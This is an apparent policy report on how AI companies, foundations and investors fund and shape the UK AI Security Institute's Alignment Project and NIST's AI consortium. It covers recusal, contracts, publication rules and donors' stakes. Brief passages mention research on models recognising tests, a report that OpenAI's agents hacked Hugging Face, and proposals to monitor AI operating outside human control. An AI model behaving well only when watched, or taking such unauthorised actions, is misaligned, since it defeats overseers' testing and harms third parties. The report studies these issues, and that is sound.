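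The published recusal rules are brief, and the guidance for applicants contains none. In its answers to applicants, the institute wrote that "conflicts of interest will be considered" from the first review onwards, to keep the assessment fair. It did not define a conflict, name the people who had to declare one or explain what would happen after a declaration. It is also unclear whether this covered advisers, or a company scoring a proposal to test its own methods. The only specific exclusion was for research sponsors. Civil servants and panel members may have followed stricter internal rules that applicants could not see.

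Applicants had to be more open than the funders. Any team with money from another source had to declare it.

### What won, and whether critical work could

The institute, Stanford, CIFAR and the ELLIS Institute have described ten of the 60 projects. Most of the ten are long-range research on how to build, train or govern AI systems, and few depend on access to a particular company's model.

LawZero is building a system it calls Scientist AI. One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. They communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little "agency" (tendency to pursue its own goals) as possible, to reduce the risk of deception. The system also tracks where web data came from and how far to trust it.

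The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are working with colleagues to study the rules and incentives around AI systems, including what a system should remember and what it should forget. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training algorithm whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to predict what kind of model training will produce. Stanford's Department of Management Science and Engineering also describes Benjamin Van Roy's attempt to model mathematically how training could produce a dangerous system, and a project led by John Duchi on the data AI agents need to reflect people's honest preferences.

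OpenAI had explained its gift as support for this kind of theoretical work, but the institute had put theory at the top of its list of questions seven months before OpenAI announced the grant. Their agreement is therefore better evidence of shared priorities than of influence.

Two of the ten projects could create problems for the companies. The ELLIS Institute team is studying test awareness, a model's ability to notice that it is being tested. If a model behaves well only when it notices a test, its developer's safety results are much less reassuring, and so are the UK institute's own. Bei Jiang's Canadian project on rare failures could help people compare models, as Brooks noted. By the recipients' accounts, the British government pays for the first project and CIFAR for the second. One would expect this pattern if companies were avoiding awkward research, but two projects are far too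 few to establish it.

The project's scope clearly included critical technical work. The institute confirmed to applicants that they could investigate new threats as well as defences. A study showing that a company's safety method fails would also help with both of the project's main problems.

Research on the companies themselves fits less well. Someone who wanted to study how AI developers handle safety incidents, or whether they keep their safety promises, would have had to present the work as a way to prevent dangerous actions by AI systems. In reply to a question about governance and policy, UK AISI welcomed non-technical proposals that matched its priorities, so it did not exclude such work. But none of the ten projects examines a company's conduct, and the institute's two main problems concern the behaviour of AI systems.

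The backers probably did not cause that omission. The institute is a technical body, and its teams wrote questions about what they know. The result still suits AI companies, because they can fund everything on the list without paying anyone to investigate the companies themselves. Public money from another program would have to cover those investigations.

### Contracts, patents and permission to publish

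A winning team's host organisation had two weeks to sign the funding agreement. The AI Security Institute first told applicants that the terms were "not negotiable", then two weeks later changed this to "typically not negotiable", so a university whose lawyers pushed for changes may have secured some. The institute also warned on the government's grants website that for-profit applicants would face extra terms set by the funding partners.

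The agreement gives a funder more leverage after the award than before it. Researchers receive their money in arrears and usually have a monthly call with their sponsor. If a team cannot complete its project, a formal review follows, and the project's funders may end the grant or ask for part of it back unless the team has valid reasons. These are normal protections against waste, but they would worry a researcher more if the funder were a company whose product had just done badly in the research, particularly because the institute did not specify who would conduct the review. At the end of a project, the institute's own team reads the final report and checks that the researchers delivered what they agreed to.

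The Alignment Project's free licence is non-exclusive, so researchers can also sell or license their work to others, and a company could not use the licence to stop its competitors from using a safety technique. But the Alignment Project appears to be a coalition rather than a legal entity, so the rights under the licence may belong to whichever funders sign the grant agreement, including any company that signs.

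The terms on publication are weaker. Applicants asked twice whether they would need approval to publish, and one said they were asking because of the number of funders in the background. UK AISI replied that any restrictions would depend on the project and its funding source. It expected standard grant rules to apply generally, with further limits where an investor wanted to protect commercial information. It advised researchers to clarify any requirements with the funder before releasing results.

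That advice is sensible for a start-up with a patent to protect, but for a university team studying a funder's methods, it means the funder may hear about a damaging result first and have a chance to object. The institute could have promised that no backer could delay or veto a grant-funded paper, but it did not do so in its guidance or its answers. Individual agreements may include such a promise.

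At least one team has published research close to two backers' own work. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) studies a technique meant to instil good behaviour partway through a model's training, before the final tuning, and cites work on it by OpenAI and Anthropic. The researchers thank the Alignment Project and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) for grants. The acknowledgement does not show which of the Alignment Project's 16 backers supplied the money, so readers cannot tell whether OpenAI helped pay for a test of a method its own researchers had studied.

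## What members of the US consortium pay, give and control

The US consortium has one fee and one model contract, so its terms are much easier to examine than the Alignment Project's. The contract is a Cooperative Research and Development Agreement (CRADA), the form US law provides for joint work between a federal laboratory and outside organisations. NIST's model version dates from December 2023, two months before the consortium launched.

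### The terms of membership

Members pay $1,000 a year, VentureBeat's *White House touts new AI safety consortium* reported at the launch. They must also make an intellectual contribution. In its call for members, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), NIST listed 17 kinds of expertise, from economic analysis to red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). It also asked for models, data and products, infrastructure for joint projects, and space for visiting researchers and workshops. NIST did not promise to use the products that members offered, so a software company could not count on the consortium adopting its tool.

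Members may give NIST more than the $1,000 minimum, but NIST may not pay members. Under the federal law on cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs), a laboratory can accept a partner's cash and lend staff or equipment in return, but it cannot fund a partner outside government. This favours rich members, since Google can assign engineers to the work for as long as it likes, while a small civil rights group has to find the money to pay anyone it sends. NIST does not appear to have published a list of payments above the minimum, so outsiders cannot tell whether any member has made one.

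The agreement provides for working groups and steering committees, but NIST's consortium manager has final authority and so can overrule a group even if all its members agree. On paper, this is firmer than the Alignment Project's guidance, which left unclear how much funders' scores counted. NIST has kept even tighter control of any groups that do national-security research. It alone will decide which members can join them, according to PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026), an automated summary of that year's official notice.

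The agreement requires a 30-day review before publication. Such reviews usually exist to catch confidential information, and a month is short compared with the years it can take to agree a technical standard. The results go into the public domain, where even organisations that never joined can use them free. A company therefore gains little by paying for access to them. It has better reasons to join if it wants to know early what NIST is planning or to influence the results.

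The agreement also excludes evaluating commercial products. The US centre tests models under separate agreements, such as those NIST announced with Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Who got in

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023) reports more than 600 applications by mid-January 2024. The consortium grew to about 280 members. NIST accepted complete applications on a first-come, first-served basis, which made it harder for officials to pick friendly organisations but favoured applicants with staff employed to monitor government notices.

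NIST's list of the first members has more than 200 names, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and several technology trade associations. Elon Musk's xAI was not among the first members. The list also includes banks, hospitals, a seed company and the New York Public Library. Some members had good reason to disagree with the developers. The Electronic Privacy Information Center and the National Fair Housing Alliance campaign against harmful uses of technology, and METR and Apollo Research test models for dangerous behaviour.

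### What the fee is worth

If all 280 members pay, NIST receives $280,000 a year. The actual figure may be lower, because organisations that cannot legally sign a CRADA can join under a different agreement. The full amount would be 2.8 percent of the $10 million maximum Congress set for the US centre in fiscal 2026, and about half a percent of the $55 million minimum for NIST's AI work.

Signature Science (2025), a Texas company, announced an agreement worth up to $3 million to develop tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities for the US centre. The consortium's fees would take almost 11 years to add up to that maximum.

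The six large developers on the first list owe a combined $6,000 a year, and no official would soften a standard to keep that money. OpenAI's $7.5 million gift to the Alignment Project is 7,500 times its $1,000 annual consortium fee.

Members' staff time is probably worth far more than their fees. If an AI specialist costs an employer $250,000 a year, including overheads, for 2,000 hours of work, each hour costs $125, and the $1,000 annual fee equals eight hours. A member that lends NIST a tenth of this person's time gives work worth $25,000 a year. If all 280 members did the same, the total would be $7 million, or 25 times the fees and 70 percent of the centre's maximum budget. Many members may never have lent anyone, but if only 50 lent that much time, it would still be worth $1.25 million, more than four times what all 280 pay in fees.

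It is unclear whether NIST still charges the fee. Neither its 2026 announcement nor its current application page mentions one, and PolicyRisk's summary describes the consortium as having "no cost to join". This is only weak evidence that NIST dropped the fee, because the 2023 call for members didn't mention it either, although the model agreement included it. Existing members have to sign an amendment rather than a new contract, and an amendment normally leaves in force whatever it does not change. The fee therefore probably still applies to them unless NIST chose to remove it.

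Larger sums could still come as voluntary payments, or through a NIST foundation if Congress creates one. For now, any corporate influence is more likely to come through the people companies send than through money.

### How a member can influence a standard

NIST had a practical reason to want the engineers who build the most capable models in its consortium. They know things about those models that few officials do, such as which tests a model can cheat on and which measurements change from one day to the next. Guidance written without them could easily be unworkable. In the original call for members, NIST quoted its adviser Jacob Taylor, who wanted the US institute to be "highly interactive because the technology is emerging so quickly".

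The same knowledge lets a company influence what a document says. In a hypothetical example, a task group is writing a standard for reporting cyberattack tests, and a typical model breaks into a simulated network in one attempt out of ten. If the standard requires the average success rate, testers will report 10 percent. If it requires the chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts, they will report about 65 percent. Both figures are correct, but a developer would rather publish the lower one, and its engineers could give reasonable statistical arguments for it. If they persuade the group, later reports on every company's models will look more reassuring without anyone having interfered with a test.

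NIST's manager could overrule the group, but only after noticing that the choice mattered. Noticing this takes expertise and time, which a small agency hopes to get from its members. Whoever writes the first draft also has an advantage, since everyone else has to argue for changes.

One of the consortium's task groups is now preparing preliminary standards for testing AI systems, which NIST calls "zero drafts". The drafts are meant to be as thorough as possible, and NIST will submit them to the private bodies that write industry standards. A large company can take part in those bodies too, so it may get two chances to shape the same text. A non-profit with ten employees would struggle to attend even the consortium's meetings.

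Members, including non-profits, openly seek influence. When the Federation of American Scientists, a non-profit, joined in 2024, its chief executive said it was proud to "help shape frameworks" for AI safety (*FAS joins US AI Safety Institute Research Consortium*, 2024). METR and the privacy campaigners are in the same consortium, so a developer's preferred wording could meet informed opposition, though how often it did depends on who turned up.

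### What the groups produced

Outsiders can't tell which members attended the consortium's meetings. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* found that NIST had not publicly shared records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. When the consortium launched, members were supposed to help with guidelines on red-teaming, tests of AI capabilities, risk management, security and the watermarking of AI-generated content. NIST has since published guidance on AI evaluation, including one document that drew on workshops with practitioners. But the agency's short public descriptions don't connect this guidance to the consortium's groups.

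Work seems to have slowed or stopped for a time. In its *AI Consortium FAQs* from July 2026, NIST said it expected activities to "resume in earnest" that August. The agency was also restarting an earlier group on chemical and biological security, though this does not show what the group had achieved.

In 2023, NIST promised that the consortium's work would be "open and transparent". By October 2026, it had dropped those words from an otherwise similar sentence on its application page. NIST now promises a complete list of activities, with their goals and outcomes, only to members.

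The missing information would be easy to collect. Each organisation's agreement must name everyone who takes part, even those who help only briefly or never meet anyone from NIST. NIST therefore already has a list of the people each company has sent, and it could publish the number per member without revealing secrets. Putting the results in the public domain helps little if people can't find out which results exist.

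### From trustworthy AI to "super intelligence"

The consortium's agenda is easier to follow than its work because NIST has to describe the agenda whenever it recruits members. Each major change to the agenda came after a decision by the president or his administration.

| Change to the consortium | Earlier decision | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023: NIST founds it to support "safe and trustworthy" AI | President Biden's executive order on AI, 30 October 2023 | 3 days |
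| March 2025: WIRED reports an amended agreement without "AI safety" or "AI fairness" | President Trump's Executive Order 14179, 23 January 2025 | About 2 months |
| May 2026: new name and six task groups | The administration's AI Action Plan, July 2025 | About 10 months |
| October 2026: "super intelligence" replaces "AI" on the application page | President Trump's order on terminology, 29 September 2026 | 3 weeks |

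The original plan had nine tasks, including measuring capabilities that could cause harm, improving red-teaming, finding ways to authenticate digital content, and studying how people make sense of AI. NIST wrote that the project was "in service of" the priorities in Biden's order.

In the 2025 agreement, NIST removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of its partners, according to WIRED's report (also available as EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove 'Ideological Bias'*). It also removed the work on authenticating content and labelling synthetic material. It instead asked partners to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". The last two phrases echo Executive Order 14179, which named both as aims of American AI policy. Whitford (2025), in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight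 messy interplay of science, politics*, noted that the president's directive on ideological bias was reaching both government scientists and their outside partners, at an agency that had long guarded its apolitical reputation.

The wider scope that NIST announced in May 2026 includes promoting the use of American AI technology. The six task groups sound less commercial than that:

- **Testing.** Members write the zero drafts, which are meant to help people check whether an AI system meets its design requirements.
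- **Annotation.** This group develops tools for a NIST program that assesses AI's risks and impacts.
- **Evaluation methods.** Members identify gaps and open questions in the science of testing AI.
- **Limits of generative AI.** With IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research funder, this group looks for ways to reduce misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack.
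- **Documentation.** Members produce templates for describing datasets, models and tests.
- **Chemical and biological security.** The restarted group shares approaches to measuring AI's effects in these fields.

All six task groups deal with measurement, documentation or risk, and none is assigned to promote American products, so the vocabulary may have changed more than the research. Some of the work that NIST reportedly dropped in 2025 may also be back. PolicyRisk's summary lists "Authenticating Digital Content" among the 2026 focus areas, although no task group is devoted to it.

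NIST asked for 17 kinds of expertise in 2023 and 11 in October 2026. It dropped seven, which were AI safety, trustworthy AI, responsible AI, fairness, red-teaming, the ways people and AI work together, and "socio-technical methodologies", which study technology along with the society that uses it. It added only security vulnerabilities, which could cover much of what red-teamers do. Nothing on the new list covers fairness as clearly, so a civil rights group would find it harder to explain what it could contribute.

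The consortium's application page now invites organisations to help build a "measurement science for super intelligence", which is almost certainly the old research program under a new name. People normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect that surpasses human abilities, as Giella (2026) points out in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. But according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the president signed an order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence". The order covers agencies' websites, reports and policy documents but leaves existing laws unchanged, as Free Press Journal's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) explained. On the consortium's page, for example, "AI metrology" (the science of measuring AI) has become "Super Intelligence Metrology", though the group is still called the NIST AI Consortium.

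NIST also uses the new term in documents unrelated to the consortium. It is inviting comments until February 2027 on a draft about evaluating "SI-driven uplift", but another notice still refers to artificial intelligence.

### Did the members or the administration change the agenda?

The administration is the better explanation for the May changes. NIST (2026) described them as following Executive Order 14179 and "mandated by" the AI Action Plan. A year earlier, NIST (2025) said Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was acting "under the direction of President Trump" when he reformed and renamed the US AI Safety Institute. The original safety agenda also came from a president, three days before NIST invited anyone to join the consortium.

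Members do not seem to have controlled the consortium's agenda, which changed with the president rather than with the membership. Two presidents gave the consortium quite different purposes, although NIST had closed it to new applicants by June 2025 and did not invite more until May 2026. Some of the changes also went against members' commercial interests. Adobe and Digimarc, both on the first membership list, sell tools for marking digital content or tracing its origin, so they probably did not ask NIST to drop work on content authentication.

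The administration's agenda suits AI developers in other ways. A consortium focused on adoption is more useful to companies selling AI than one focused on fairness. The US centre has moved in the same direction. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses the centre's latest name, describes the centre as industry's "primary point of contact" in government. The centre's duties include opposing other countries' "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology, although it also evaluates risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

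Companies may well have influenced these priorities, but they did not need the consortium to do it. Lawler (2026) reported in *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* that leaders from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord at the White House when the president adopted "super intelligence" in September. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, appeared to be leading the push for the term within the industry. A company with that kind of access can argue for a new national policy directly, and NIST will then apply it to the consortium. Returning every member's $1,000 would therefore not protect the agenda from industry influence.

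### What members may say in public

The 2026 amendment gave NIST more control over its contributors. Members may now describe the consortium publicly only in a short statement that NIST wrote. It says that the member is collaborating with NIST on a new science of measurement, and that NIST does not evaluate commercial products under the consortium or endorse any product used. It also says where to find the official notices. In its July guidance, NIST prohibits any further statements and warns that it "will take appropriate action" against members who go beyond the wording, without explaining what that action would be.

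The rule also applies to social media. Under the guidance, members who want to say they are excited to have joined should use the official statement. They can repost news about NIST's AI work, but only if NIST published it first.

Anyone who wants to publish an opinion piece must send NIST a draft, which staff will pass to the public affairs office to "review and clear". The guidance does not limit this to articles about the consortium, though NIST probably meant it to, since a company such as Microsoft could not send the agency everything it publishes about AI. The guidance also lists no grounds for refusing a piece and sets no deadline for a decision, whereas the 2023 agreement specified a number of days for its review before publication.

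Some of this is justified, because a company could use its membership to imply that NIST had approved its product, and a fixed disclaimer prevents that. But a ban on false claims of endorsement would have been enough. Under the wider rule, a privacy group that thinks developers have too much say over a draft standard can object inside the task group, but it risks losing its place if it tells the public what happened. The Federation of American Scientists' proud remark from 2024 would break the rule today.

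These limits make corporate influence harder to detect, because NIST publishes no meeting records and attendees may not describe the meetings. They also let NIST put pressure on members, the reverse of the usual worry about outside contributions, because a member that has invested staff time in a standard has something to lose if NIST expels it. Companies have already adjusted to the government's preferences in smaller ways. After the September order, some told Lawler that they planned to say "SI" when they met the president or worked with federal agencies, while others did not expect the term to catch on elsewhere.

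## Foundations as funders and their own ties to AI companies

Replacing company money with philanthropy removes only part of the conflict of interest in co-funded programs. Foundations have no models for a government to test, but several of the donors behind AI safety philanthropy have invested in AI developers. Another problem with foundation funding is that a few donors with similar views supply most of the money.

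### Where the foundations' money comes from

Schmidt Sciences is the Alignment Project backer whose wealth is easiest to trace. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and his wife Wendy founded it in 2024. *Risk Capital in Action*, a profile of the couple's giving, cites a 2019 securities filing in which Eric Schmidt held roughly 4 million class C shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company. Alphabet has since split each share into 20, so he would have about 80 million if he had kept them all. A one-dollar rise in the share price would then add about $80 million to his wealth. That is eight times what his foundation gave to AI safety in 2025, according to *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, an online digest for grant seekers. He may have sold many of the shares, but money he made at Google still helps pay for the Alignment Project, which Google does not fund.

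Schmidt also invested in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the round, and the other investors included the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and a non-profit called the Center for Emerging Risk Research. All four now fund AI safety work, directly or through their foundations. Anthropic's announcement of the round does not show what they hold today.

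The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund is much harder to check. It pools money from many donors and has raised more than $30 million and made more than 150 grants, according to Manifund's *AISTOF, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund*. In a draft now marked as very out of date, Manifold Markets (2025) described the donors as individuals who give $100,000 to $10 million a year. Neither page names them. If one of them owned a large stake in a tested firm, readers of the Alignment Project's list of backers could not tell.

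UK AISI also lists Halcyon Futures and Renaissance Philanthropy as backers without saying who funds them. Since Renaissance helps administer OpenAI's grant, listing a philanthropy as a backer does not always mean it is a separate source of funds.

The table includes some large funders that do not back the Alignment Project, because they pay for much of the research around it.

| Funder | Backs the Alignment Project? | Main source of money | Documented tie to an AI developer |
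|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt Sciences | Yes | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | He held Alphabet shares in 2019 and invested in Anthropic in 2021 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Yes | Individual donors, unnamed | None documented |
| Halcyon Futures | Yes | Unstated in the project's list | None documented |
| Renaissance Philanthropy | Yes | Donors whose funds it manages | Helps administer OpenAI's grant |
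| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | No | Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and invested in Anthropic in 2021 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | No | Jaan Tallinn | He led Anthropic's 2021 round |
| Macroscopic | No | Unstated in the digest | Invested in Anthropic in 2021 as the Center for Emerging Risk Research |
| OpenAI Foundation | No | Its stake in OpenAI | Owns a large part of the company |

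Foundations and AI companies also have personal ties. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021. Fortune (2025) reported that he later took a job at Anthropic, where his wife is president.

These ties are weaker than a company's direct interest, because the staff who choose a foundation's grants are usually not the people who own the shares. Still, a shareholder has the same reason as the company to prefer research that helps sell its models. A donor who plans to give the shares away has this interest too, since a higher share price means more money for good causes.

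### When oversight depends on AI share prices

The problem of foundations' ties to AI companies could soon become much larger. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, discussed the planned stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI with Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. An outside estimate put the new philanthropic wealth from the listings at $370 billion. Berger said American philanthropy would gain roughly $40 billion a year if the owners of that wealth gave away about a tenth of it annually. Smith expected Coefficient and the OpenAI Foundation to handle much of the money, and described Coefficient as a favourite of Anthropic executives. Berger replied that Coefficient was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation".

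Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argued that independent scrutiny of AI is coming to depend on the valuations of the companies under scrutiny. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, an essay on a forum for effective altruists, raises the same concern about Anthropic's employees becoming the main funders of organisations meant to oversee Anthropic. This is mostly a forecast for now, since most of the money Coefficient has given away came from Moskovitz and Tuna's fortune. But if much of the field were funded by Anthropic shares, and a researcher in the field found a flaw serious enough to halt a release, the share price would fall and reduce the budgets of the groups that look for such flaws.

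Funders have suddenly lost their money before. Sam Bankman-Fried backed work on the risks of AI, and his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, invested $500 million in Anthropic. After FTX collapsed in 2022, its bankruptcy led to demands that charities return grants from its Future Fund. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* gives the counterargument that nobody could reclaim gifts funded by shares that employees had earned legitimately, even if the industry crashed. That protects money charities have already received, but a crash could still reduce later gifts.

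### Investors who want a return

The Safe AI Fund and Sympatico Ventures, the two investors among the backers, have different interests from the foundations. Suppose a fund pays £500,000 for a tenth of a start-up that makes software for monitoring AI agents. If an AI developer buys the start-up for £50 million, the fund receives £5 million. If the research shows that this kind of monitoring doesn't work, the fund probably loses its money, even though the public has learned something valuable.

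The investor will therefore prefer research that leads to a product and want to stay on good terms with the few companies big enough to buy it. This conflict is at least easy to see, because nobody expects a venture fund to be neutral. The institute can also limit the fund's role to projects that might become businesses.

Some funders, such as Macroscopic, make grants and also invest for profit in the fields they care about. People who invest in AI companies and spend the proceeds on safety can reasonably argue that other investors would have financed those companies anyway and spent the profits on something else. But an investment looks like an endorsement, and it can be awkward to criticize a company after helping to launch it.

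### How a few donors can tilt a public program

Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts the funder's commitments to AI safety research, security and training at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion expected in 2026. These totals cover far more than the alignment and oversight projects for which Transformer counted $12 million in 2024.

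Coefficient supplied nearly three quarters of the money from the listed funders in 2025, according to the *Bulletin*'s rough estimates. Its expected share falls to about 56 percent in 2026, but Coefficient, the OpenAI Foundation and the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy are together expected to account for almost 90 percent that year. The totals include some double counting because these funders also give to each other.

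Separate funders can share people and contribute to the same research funds, so a government that enlists several of them does not necessarily get several independent opinions. JueYan Zhang, a former hedge fund manager, runs the Tactical Opportunities Fund and advises on grants for Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund. Schmidt Sciences, another backer, also lists him among its staff and advisers in *JueYan Zhang*. Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences both contribute to a pool of research money alongside Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*.

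Many of these funders worry most about catastrophe, such as an AI system that escapes human control or helps someone make a biological weapon. They can shift a government's agenda by choosing which of its programs to support. As in the invented Tarn example, the government could move its own money to subjects the funders left out, such as discrimination by AI systems. But part of the foundations' gift would then, in effect, pay for work they did not choose, and they might not give again.

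A register of financial interests would not reveal this kind of influence, because a foundation that favours alignment usually believes in it, and may be right. It usually has nothing to hide, unlike a company that steers money away from an embarrassing topic. The UK institute also chose alignment as a priority itself, and its staff come from many of the same circles as the foundations, so donors have probably strengthened an existing preference rather than created one.

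A foundation that co-funds a government research program can help define its subject. In February 2023, for example, the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US government funder of basic research outside medicine, opened a $20 million program called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's own foundation. NSF announced the first awards, worth $10.9 million, that October. The call for proposals excluded research that would make systems safer mainly as a side effect of improving their general performance. People worried about advanced AI often draw that distinction, because general improvements can also make a system more dangerous. NSF's peer reviewers could choose only among proposals that fit the call.

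In December 2023, Republican and Democratic leaders of the House science committee wrote to NIST's director raising concerns about its plans to fund outside research for the new US AI Safety Institute. They complained that NIST had not publicly invited competing proposals or explained how it would choose a recipient. They also said that AI safety research was often self-referential and short of outside review. Press reports identified the planned recipient as RAND, a policy research organisation that had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, was also a trustee of the body that helps choose Anthropic's board until he stepped down in December 2023.

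In the RAND case, public money would have gone to a group that a foundation already supported, which is the reverse of co-funding. The lawmakers were right to object to the lack of competition, regardless of who RAND's donors were. Their point about self-reference is also fair, but self-reference is partly a result of the field's small size, since the people best able to judge a proposal often know its author and share a funder.

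### What foundations can pay for

The strongest case for philanthropy is that it pays for work that companies avoid and governments start too late. After OpenAI's agents hacked the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood Research to help investigate. Redwood had received $36 million from Coefficient the previous November, and Berger told Smith that such expertise would not exist without philanthropic support. Redwood could do the work because its research had been funded for years before the incident. The example supports the case only in part, because Redwood's access depended on OpenAI's consent.

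*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie et al., 2026) draws on 14 expert interviews to propose an international group that would look for public signs of AI systems operating outside human control, such as suspicious network connections or conversations that users have shared. It rates steady funding from outside the industry as the most useful structural step and argues that philanthropists could fund the initial work now. Companies have little reason to fund a permanent search for their own failures, and governments may not act until after a disaster. It is not obvious whether a foundation with large holdings of Anthropic shares would count as outside the industry.

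Foundations can also move quickly. Coefficient approved $10 million for an institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after the first conversation. A typical Coefficient grant now needs approval from only one person besides the lead investigator. The Alignment Project took more than six months after its launch to announce winners, although it had to compare over 800 applications while Coefficient was considering one. The risk of moving this fast is that a single misjudgement can waste millions of dollars. Private donors can accept that risk more easily than a minister spending public money can.

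These advantages give foundations good reason to fund independent groups but less reason to fund government programs, where donations must go through the slower public process. A foundation that joins such a program benefits from the government's experts and standing with researchers, but gives up much of its own speed.

### A private foundation for NIST

Some members of Congress want to give NIST a permanent way to raise private money. The Expanding Partnerships for Innovation and Competitiveness Act, introduced in 2024, would have created a non-profit Foundation for Standards and Metrology to do this. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025, and NIST still has no such foundation. Any version pending now will also lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

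A foundation could pay for fellowships or equipment faster than the federal budget allows, and one $10 million gift would match the most that the US centre could receive from Congress for fiscal 2026. A gift of that size would also be much riskier than the consortium's $1,000 fee. If tested firms could donate, their money would reach NIST under a charity's name, and if they were barred, their shareholders, such as the donors in the table, could still give. The foundation could usefully fund work that Congress neglects, but its effect on independence would depend on whether it named its donors and whether it let them choose projects.

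### Resolution

In 2026, philanthropy competed directly with the UK institute for staff. Resolution, a non-profit launched that June under the name Sequent, aims to find better grounds for confidence that very powerful AI systems will be safe, and to use AI to speed up the research. Geoffrey Irving, the UK institute's chief scientist, leads it. Two of the other six founders, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, came from the institute's alignment team, and Resolution said more of the team's researchers would join. The other four came from Timaeus, a research non-profit.

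Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes $108 million in base funding and another $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. Coefficient, Resolution's only funder so far, calls the grant its largest for AI safety. At launch, Resolution hoped to raise $100 million to $150 million.

At the exchange rate used above for the Chancellor's announcement, the full grant is about £119 million:

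| Public sum | Amount | Resolution's full grant in comparison |
|---|---|---|
| The whole Alignment Project | £27 million | 4.4 times as much |
| The UK institute's planned budget for 2026/27 | £60 million | About twice as much |
| The extra money for the institute in October 2026 | £120 million | Almost the same |

The guaranteed part of Resolution's grant alone is worth about three times as much as the Alignment Project. The whole grant would pay for about 265 awards of the project's average size. The Alignment Project spread its money across 60 teams in eight countries, while Resolution will concentrate its money in one organisation, whose research directors report to Irving. Having everyone in one place should help researchers combine their ideas, which is Resolution's main argument for its size. It will also give one funder and one scientist influence over a large part of the field.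 Resolution plans to pass on a small part of its base grant to other groups.

#### When Irving and his colleagues left

Irving joined the institute from Google DeepMind in December 2023 and started work there in April 2024. In *Reflections on AISI*, he wrote that he would be "leaving AISI soon" to return to the San Francisco Bay Area and start a non-profit. The post mentions the institute's tests of Anthropic's Mythos model but predates the announcement of Resolution, so he must have written it between April and June 2026. Resolution's launch post in June still listed him as the institute's chief scientist. His exact last day is unclear, and the launch post gives no leaving dates for Holness-Tofts or Pfau either.

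Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) dates the grant announcement to the week of 10 July. Resolution says that six weeks passed between its first conversation with Coefficient and confirmation of the grant, so the talks began by the end of May. Irving therefore probably discussed the grant while he still worked for the government. Officials are allowed to plan their next job, and Coefficient neither backs the Alignment Project nor builds models that the institute tests. But an official in that position has a personal reason to stay on good terms with a funder, even if the funder gives the government nothing.

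#### What it means to be outbid

Irving gave family reasons for leaving and called the institute his favourite job to date, so Coefficient's money does not by itself explain his move. Pay may matter more for the people Resolution recruits next. Resolution offers salaries "well above nonprofit and academic norms", though without the company shares that AI developers can offer. Coefficient also encourages its grantees to pay more to attract staff. Resolution acknowledges that experienced researchers are scarce and that it may make the shortage worse for others. Berger told Smith that government institutes have had trouble keeping staff, and used this as an argument for philanthropy. The argument is reasonable, but less convincing when philanthropy is also hiring those institutes' staff.

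The departures may help explain why the Alignment Project's second round never opened, though a lack of money may have been the main obstacle. Holness-Tofts led the project's strategy and operations, according to MATS's *Alex Holness-Tofts*. He and the chief scientist had left or were leaving by the summer, when the round was due to open. The departures also matter for the 60 existing projects, some of which could need the institute's advice into 2028.

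A foundation can therefore change a public body's agenda without giving it any money, by making it easier for one kind of expert to leave. How much damage this does depends on the work those experts did. Irving wrote that some of the institute's research is valuable because it happens inside government, and some because independent people do it. Alignment theory can move to a non-profit without much loss to the public, particularly as Resolution intends to publish openly, but testing unreleased models and advising ministers are harder to move. Before he left, Irving spent about 80 percent of his time advising teams across the institute, so Britain lost an adviser to those teams as well as an alignment researcher.

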